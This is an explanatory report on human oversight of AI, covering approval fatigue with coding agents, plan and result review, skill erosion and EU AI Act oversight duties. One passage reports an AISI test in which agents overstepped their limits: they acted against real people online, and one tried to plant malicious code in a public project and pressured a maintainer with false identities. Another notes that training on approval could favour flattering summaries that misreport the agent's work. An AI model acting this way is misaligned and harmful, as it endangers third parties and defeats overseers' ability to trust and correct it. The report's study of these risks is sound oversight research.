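Research from outside Anthropic also finds that people give up on prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files, and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The number of prompts and the missing information are separate faults. Because the paper examined only reported problems, it can't show how often prompts prevent them.

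Asking people for approval less often would fix only the problem of fatigue. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect.

People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts, written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had a model review them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

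People with standing rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions. Those who judged every action stopped roughly 60%, a difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and automated review stopped 14.5 points more than people with standing rules did. So people who judged every action did at least as well as the model, unlike in Anthropic's study. But their job was easier than a programmer's, because they had only 18 decisions to make and saw so many bad actions that they had little time to become complacent.

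The standing rules did badly because people put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the overreaching actions back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people did not reliably save time once Yan included the minutes they spent setting the rules.

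### Does the design of agents wear reviewers down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents weakens the human oversight those agents depend on. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can follow, so she loses track of what it is doing. Most of its requests for approval are harmless, so she starts granting them out of habit. When a dangerous one arrives, she isn't paying enough attention to notice it and lacks the background to understand it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to step in. She may also lose the skill to do the work herself, which the next section covers.

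Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth, confident summaries. Those summaries are easier to skim, so users will examine them even less. Training on approval encourages flattery in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues present this risk to oversight as a potential one and do not measure it in any deployed agent.

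The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits their account of fatigue. Anthropic's usage data is harder to interpret. New users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when it matters. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are checking whether the work is going well, which doesn't mean they are watching for dangerous commands.

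Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, several of which would have helped the developer with the invoices. Under "strategic friction", she might have had to list the branches she expected to lose before seeing the agent's command. "Decision design" would reserve her attention for actions that need human judgement, such as changes to the shared server, and group related changes for her to review together. Her employer could monitor her reviewing, for instance by checking whether she spends less time on each review as the work gets more complex, or by planting known errors. The other three groups are training, including regular practice without the agent; breaks and shifts; and roles in which the reviewer does not benefit from getting the work approved.

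Separating the roles deals most directly with the conflict between using an agent and checking it, but a second person's time is expensive, and waiting for her removes much of the speed that makes agents attractive. Users could probably turn off the harder questions meant to add friction, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission prompts switched off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from other kinds of automation, so companies would need to test them on agents.

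A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is running. Mitchell and colleagues point to this difference in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People are certainly adapting, but many have done so by no longer reading the approval prompts.

### Reviewing plans, limits and results instead

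Some companies have concluded that people should stop approving individual actions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues that human approval fails because people stop paying attention. He would make a named person responsible for whatever an agent does and rely on narrow permissions, automated safeguards and complete logs. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells agent services and would profit if customers dropped a slow human checkpoint.

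A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts, set limits on what it may do, and review the result. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes checkpoints of this kind in the coding agent Devin, one for the plan and another for the finished change. A plan is short and readable, and users can judge it by what they want. Rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started the task. This may be why Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

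Agents could then prompt users only before steps that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would produce eight prompts, few enough to read properly. However, the estimate relies on a model's classification of the actions, and an agent that mistook an irreversible action for a reversible one would skip a prompt when the user most needed it.

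| What the developer reviews | What she can catch | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | A harmful step before it happens, if she understands the command | A rare danger among many harmless requests |
| The plan | A wrong goal or a poor approach | Departures from the plan, and details it leaves out |
| The limits | Nothing during the run, but they can rule out whole kinds of action | Harm done with permitted actions |
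| The finished code | Faults in the product | Side effects elsewhere, and anything she can no longer undo |

In the invoice example, a plan to correct the dates, run the tests and clean up old branches would have looked fine. The agent chose the wrong branches, and she could have seen that only in the command. Denying the agent permission to delete anything on the server would have prevented the loss, but only if she had thought of it beforehand. Limits on single actions also cannot prevent every harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines cases in which steps that are each allowed add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and update a public web page could publish the records on that page.

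People also trust plans and results further than they should. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who had used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers worked hard on settings, instructions and joint planning, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more material than anyone can read. The shortcuts suited the small tasks these developers delegated, but would be riskier after a run of several hours, when the agent has had more time to depart from the plan.

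Reading an agent's full log afterwards is not a reliable way to catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when an agent's actions appeared in a long, detailed list.

### Can people judge the finished work?

Having people check an agent's results instead of its actions works only if they can tell a good result from a bad one. In the think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues, professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave. As stated in the instructions, the data had no record of who had left, so they needed a stand-in for that information.

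Left to itself, the agent tended to make the stand-in from certain columns of the data and then predict it from the same columns. For instance, it might label people with long working hours as leavers, then use working hours to predict who would leave. The resulting model had a measured accuracy of 90% or more, but it only reproduced the agent's own formula. Of the 15 people who finished a model, 11 had this flaw in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it, including four experts in data science. Two participants had agents check the work and still missed the flaw.

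The study also measured whether people could explain what they had made. The seven who understood their work best had completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it less. Experts more often decided how to proceed, while novices tended to approve what the agent proposed. But three of the eight experts handed nearly everything to the agent and scored zero for understanding.

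All the participants worked for one company, and the time limit probably sharpened the trade-off between finishing and understanding, since real job applicants had several days for the same assessment. Still, the study suggests that reviewers can miss problems even when they check an agent's plan as well as its results. A plan could have stated in one sentence how the agent would construct the stand-in, but only someone who knew why that mattered would have objected. Even this knowledge may not be enough. The analysts who advised a fictional farming cooperative were qualified to question their agent's choices but mostly accepted them.

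### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026 a human reviewer stopped an agent from doing serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing several on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused.

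This maintainer was in a much better position than a developer on her fiftieth prompt. The maintainer had not given the agent its task, gained nothing from its success, and had one proposed change to judge, in a familiar project. The change could not enter the project without approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these conditions, and an organisation can arrange some of them by having someone other than the agent's user approve changes to important systems.

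We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers would catch such a change. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

The people running the evaluation had less success than the maintainer. The agents' unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They had the authority and the means to intervene from the start but had not known they needed to. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during an evaluation.

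## Does using AI erode the skill that oversight needs?

The maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code already knew the project the code was meant to change. People usually gain that familiarity by doing the work themselves, and AI now does more of the work. Capable reviewers at a hospital or a software company could therefore become poor ones, even if nobody leaves.

### The operator's missing practice

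Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation erodes operators' skill in industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also watches the machine and takes over when it fails. She now rarely runs the plant, so she gets little practice. But when she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than an operator who runs the plant every day, and she probably has less. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives her fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

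It doesn't help much to have the operator just watch and call a supervisor if something looks wrong. The supervisor is out of practice too, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

The same thing could happen in the hospital from the earlier routing example. Sending the radiologist only the hard scans takes away four-fifths of her reading. When the AI fails, she has to read every scan, including the kind she no longer sees.

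Bainbridge's argument covers three problems. An experienced operator can lose a skill, because physical skills fade without use and people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. A newer operator may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Finally, even a skilled operator can lose track of the current situation. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. However well trained, someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this picture, which researchers now call situation awareness.

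### Did Polish doctors get worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

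| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

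Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, over periods of about the same length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking and did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been partly due to luck.

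The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average, yet these doctors' rate with AI was no higher than their rate before AI was introduced, and possibly lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because exposure to AI had already made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. But the figures would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

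Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which a clinic could probably reverse more easily than a loss of knowledge.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no such decline. The study followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept their high detection rate without AI, and weaker ones showed no significant change. This study was also observational. In both studies the doctors still did a large share of their examinations without AI, so neither shows what would happen in a clinic that used it for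 every examination.

### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a coding task using Trio, a library (ready-made code) that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

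According to Anthropic, which published the trial in January 2026, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which asked engineers to find and diagnose errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task and probably learned from fixing them.

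The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the engineer did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked the AI a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
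| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

Engineers who used the AI to understand the library did about as well as people without it. But the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so someone curious about how a library works might have scored well under any conditions.

A larger set of experiments found a similar pattern in arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 585 people worked through fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then took the chatbot away. People who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People are unlikely to forget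 fractions in fifteen minutes, so the chatbot users had probably missed some practice or stopped trying as hard.

Other trials found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a trial in which law students who used AI to work out a set of legal rules later applied them better without it, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

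These results may differ because some people handed over more of their thinking to AI than others. Among the undergraduates who used AI, 61% mainly worked with it, for instance by asking for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. Half of the engineers in the table relied on it to write or fix their code. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews this research and finds the same pattern in many of the trials, but points out that none of them randomly assigned how much thinking people did for themselves. She also argues that the evidence does not support any claim, positive or negative, about AI's effect on a whole population's skills.

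Existing expertise may matter too. The Signal, a newsletter, reports on a trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. After three months, lawyers with access to an AI drafting tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without it. Juniors had improved most while using the tool, but the advantage on the test without it was largest among senior lawyers. Juniors who had had access to the tool got more good results on that test than juniors who had not, but also more poor ones.

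### Work that its author can't explain

A skilled programmer can still not know the code an AI has just written for her. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete games.

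Students with weak programming backgrounds used the agent to produce games as accurate as those of stronger students, but they understood the games less well. A manager could not have told from the finished games alone which students could repair one.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested something closer to oversight. Its 35 participants wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with a chatbot, then searched both for faults the researchers had planted. On average, they found 11% more faults in their own code and finished 20% faster. Only 36% said they understood their own code better than the generated code, so many people may not notice this gap. The pieces of code were very short, and the gap could be wider or narrower in a large system.

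### Which skills can safely lapse?

One view is that losing a skill to a machine is usually just progress. Few people can still do long division quickly, but calculators have not made accounting less safe. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who can no longer find a faint bleed unaided is no worse off than an accountant who needs a calculator.

That depends on whether anyone must still detect the machine's failures or do its job when it stops. Calculators rarely give a wrong answer to the sum someone typed, and a broken one is easy to replace. People still need a rough sense of how large the answer should be, so they notice when they have typed an extra zero. The hypothetical bleed detector misses some bleeds, and the hospital relies on its radiologists to find them. The radiologists can't safely lose that skill until something else can find the missed bleeds reliably.

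Automated checks may sometimes oversee AI better than people do. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so it is hard to argue that every programmer must stay good at vetting commands. Someone still has to be able to tell when the check has stopped working, but a few specialists could do that.

Bainbridge identified other cases in which nobody needs the skill to take over. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, it can shut itself down. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, no operator could react in time, so it needs a reliable automatic response. She thought that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The hard cases are systems that can't stop safely, such as an aircraft in flight or an emergency department at night.

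Programmers can probably let themselves forget the exact wording of commands. Anthropic expects this knowledge to matter less as AI writes more code, and it concentrated its quiz on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. The AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to find out why an AI's code fails.

### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

The best-tested remedy is to change what the AI gives learners. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had no AI. In another trial, with 968 people, the AI commented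 on participants' attempts at empathic communication instead of writing for them, and they improved by about one standard deviation. A hospital could similarly have trainees read each scan before the AI comments on their reading. These trials involved learners, so they provide little evidence about whether hints would preserve an expert's skill.

Making AI assistance slightly inconvenient might also help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) deducted points when people used AI help with logic puzzles. People who faced larger deductions asked for help half as often, and their unaided performance improved somewhat more, but both differences could be due to chance.

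Regular practice without AI is the most obvious way for experts to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this idea, but their results conflict. Doctors at all the centres still worked without AI much of the time, yet detection fell in Poland but not at the other centre. Neither study varied the amount of practice, so a clinic can't tell from them how much is enough. Rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work is one way to schedule this practice, but the evidence doesn't show how much unassisted work they need.

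Practising without AI can also harm real patients if the AI would have caught something the doctor missed. A radiologist can avoid this by recording her own reading of a scan before she sees the AI's. This would at least give her practice without depriving the patient of the AI's reading, although the experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer measured the quality of decisions, not whether skills lasted.

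Simulators avoid the risk to patients. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning fast reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Radiologists can get realistic practice more easily than plant operators, because a set of old scans with known outcomes already works as a simulator. They cannot learn from old scans what state the current queue is in when the software fails, so they also need a clear display of which scans the software has processed, and time to check it.

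Aviation is the usual model for such training, since airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. But the aviation evidence people cite most often in this debate, as Fortune (2025) does in its report on the Polish study, is that crews have relied too heavily on automation. This shows that the danger is real even in a field with a lot of simulator training, but not how much the training reduces it or whether the same methods would work for radiologists or programmers.

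Some organisations may prefer to train people thoroughly before giving them AI. The patent lawyers' results fit this idea, because the seniors, who had learned their trade without the tool, kept the largest advantage when they had to work without it. But seniors differ from juniors in many other ways, and the trial did not require anyone to reach a certain standard before getting access. According to its registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the tool also came with training in how to use it, which may explain part of the gain. The law students did better with AI from the start, so banning it for all beginners could hold some of them back.

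An organisation has to test people without the AI to find out whether any remedy works. Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle of their experiment to predict performance at the end, when the AI was no longer available. Their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

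## Does a legal duty to keep a human in the loop work?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will soon require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, including many of the tools radiologists use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists other examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The oversight duties don't apply yet, so there is no track record to judge them by, but there is evidence about whether people can do what the law will require.

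### What suppliers must make possible

Article 14 of the Act requires the "provider", usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The hospital examples are illustrations.

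| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | The radiologist knows which bleeds the tool tends to miss, and can see when it has stopped processing scans |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | She knows that she may read the absence of a flag as reassurance |
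| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of a bleed |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can report a bleed the tool missed, or move a scan up the queue |
| 14(4)(e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can switch the tool off without losing any scans |

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each output. A radiologist who could veto reports or switch off the tool might satisfy them, so Article 14 mostly requires that oversight be possible, not that a human be in the loop in the strict sense. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration,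 border control and asylum.

The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for its customers to carry out. Either way, overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't state how many errors they should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such a requirement. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar duties that are even less specific.

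The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the "deployer", has its own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk. The managers in Polish employment offices who forbade advisers to override a profiling tool would have had trouble reconciling that ban with the duty to give overseers authority.

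However, deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 does not limit how many cases an overseer handles in an hour. If a hospital bought the bleed detector and then halved the time for each scan, a regulator who objected would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. Patients might not be told about the tool either. Deployers must tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, so the duty does not cover a tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

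### When do the duties apply?

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date applies to medical devices, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms.

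The delay came partly because technical standards were not ready. A supplier that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so these standards will largely determine what Article 14 requires in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

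Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. If the first copy of a bleed detector went on sale in 2027, a private hospital could install a new copy in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

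Medical AI may never come fully under Article 14. The July amendment requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws give equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. A broader proposal from December 2025, described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, would remove AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether but would let the Commission add specific rules later.

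### When is a decision automated?

An older EU law already restricts decisions made without people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

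An organisation could seemingly avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

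In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the judgment to mean that a decision counts as automated if the automated result was decisive, even if an employee had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet all the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

This test is sensible but hard to apply. A loan officer who nearly always follows a reliable credit score may still be judging each case for herself, so a court would need to know what she examined and whether she would have noticed a wrong score. Laux and Ruschemeier say that it remains unclear how much human involvement is required, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made a decision. The rules may also change, since amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment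 took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's assessment.

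### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The best-known critic of these policies is Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting for its biases. He concluded that the policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make it acceptable for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can point to the employee who checks a tool instead of defending the tool on its merits.

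The EDPS paper supports the first argument by listing assumptions it considers wrong or too optimistic. One is that overseers have the authority to make changes. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Another assumption is that overseers know what to do. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, but many of them reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores.

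A third assumption is that overseers want to protect the people affected. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set volume targets, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its points, so they can't show how often oversight fails. Some involve simple formulas rather than AI. Still, the cases suggest that better interfaces or training often would not have solved the problem. In Robodebt, for example, a well-trained employee with a clear screen would still have had a quota to meet. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, freedom to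 act, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 at least partly cover the first three but don't explicitly address the overseer's intentions.

### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, found that intentions mattered. According to the EDPS, the researchers studied 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some made decisions with an AI system's recommendations and others without. One of the two AI systems was designed to reduce bias. The researchers also held interviews and workshops.

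The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or implied them.

A hypothetical example shows why it is a problem if reviewers follow unfair advice as often as fair advice. Suppose a tool recommends interviews for 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Reviewers adopt its answer for 80% of candidates and judge the rest themselves, inviting 35% of each sex. In total, 390 men and 310 women are invited, so the gap shrinks from 100 people to 80. It shrinks only because the reviewers sometimes ignore the tool and are unbiased when they do. If the tool had recommended men and women equally, the same reviewers would have left no gap.

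The experiment is good evidence that an employer shouldn't use human review to justify buying a biased tool, but it doesn't show that overseers could never detect discrimination. Bias is often visible only across many decisions, so someone who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice it. An auditor comparing the tool's results for men and women could quickly find the gap in this example.

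### Trust in a system with a person in it

Research on public attitudes supports Green's second argument, that oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk decisions when a person is involved. They expect a person to catch problems, consider individual circumstances, explain the result and take responsibility. They also expect to have a better chance of changing a person's mind. Even a purely symbolic human role can make the process feel more familiar.

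Much of this research asks people how they feel about imagined decisions, so it may overstate the effect on someone who urgently needs a loan or a scan. But the reasons people give are about what they expect the reviewer to be able to do. A patient who feels reassured by a radiologist's presence is mistaken if the radiologist has twenty seconds per scan and can't explain the tool's output.

The AI Act also aims to win public confidence, because the EU wants people and companies to adopt AI. An oversight duty could win that confidence without making decisions safer. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it.

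### Is it enough to warn people about automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The Act doesn't explain why it singles out this bias, and the provider's only explicit duty concerning it is to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The deployer's duties don't mention it.

Automation bias has many causes, and the provider controls only some of them, through the interface and the instructions. The hospital controls the workload, the training, the complexity of each job and what happens to staff who object. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on the login screen and claim to have done its part, even if the radiologist still had forty scans waiting. Laux and Ruschemeier think there is a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement.

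A warning may help, as it did in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, but even a 20-hour course did not stop flawed advice from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. The July amendment also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Emphasizing this one bias too much could backfire. A supplier worried about liability might design its tool to cast doubt on its own output, so that overseers reject more of it. Wrong rejections would harm the hospital and its patients. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have accepted this risk because it prefers human mistakes to a gradual transfer of power to machines.

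The duty will also be hard to enforce. If the radiologist misses a bleed, no one can tell from one case whether automation bias was the cause, and recreating her working conditions in an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings staff received or use time stamps to see how long each decision took.

In other fields the parties may not even agree that there was an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The supplier's standard is that any group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by that standard. But the difference is one person, and the employer might reasonably conclude that the process was fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such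 thresholds.

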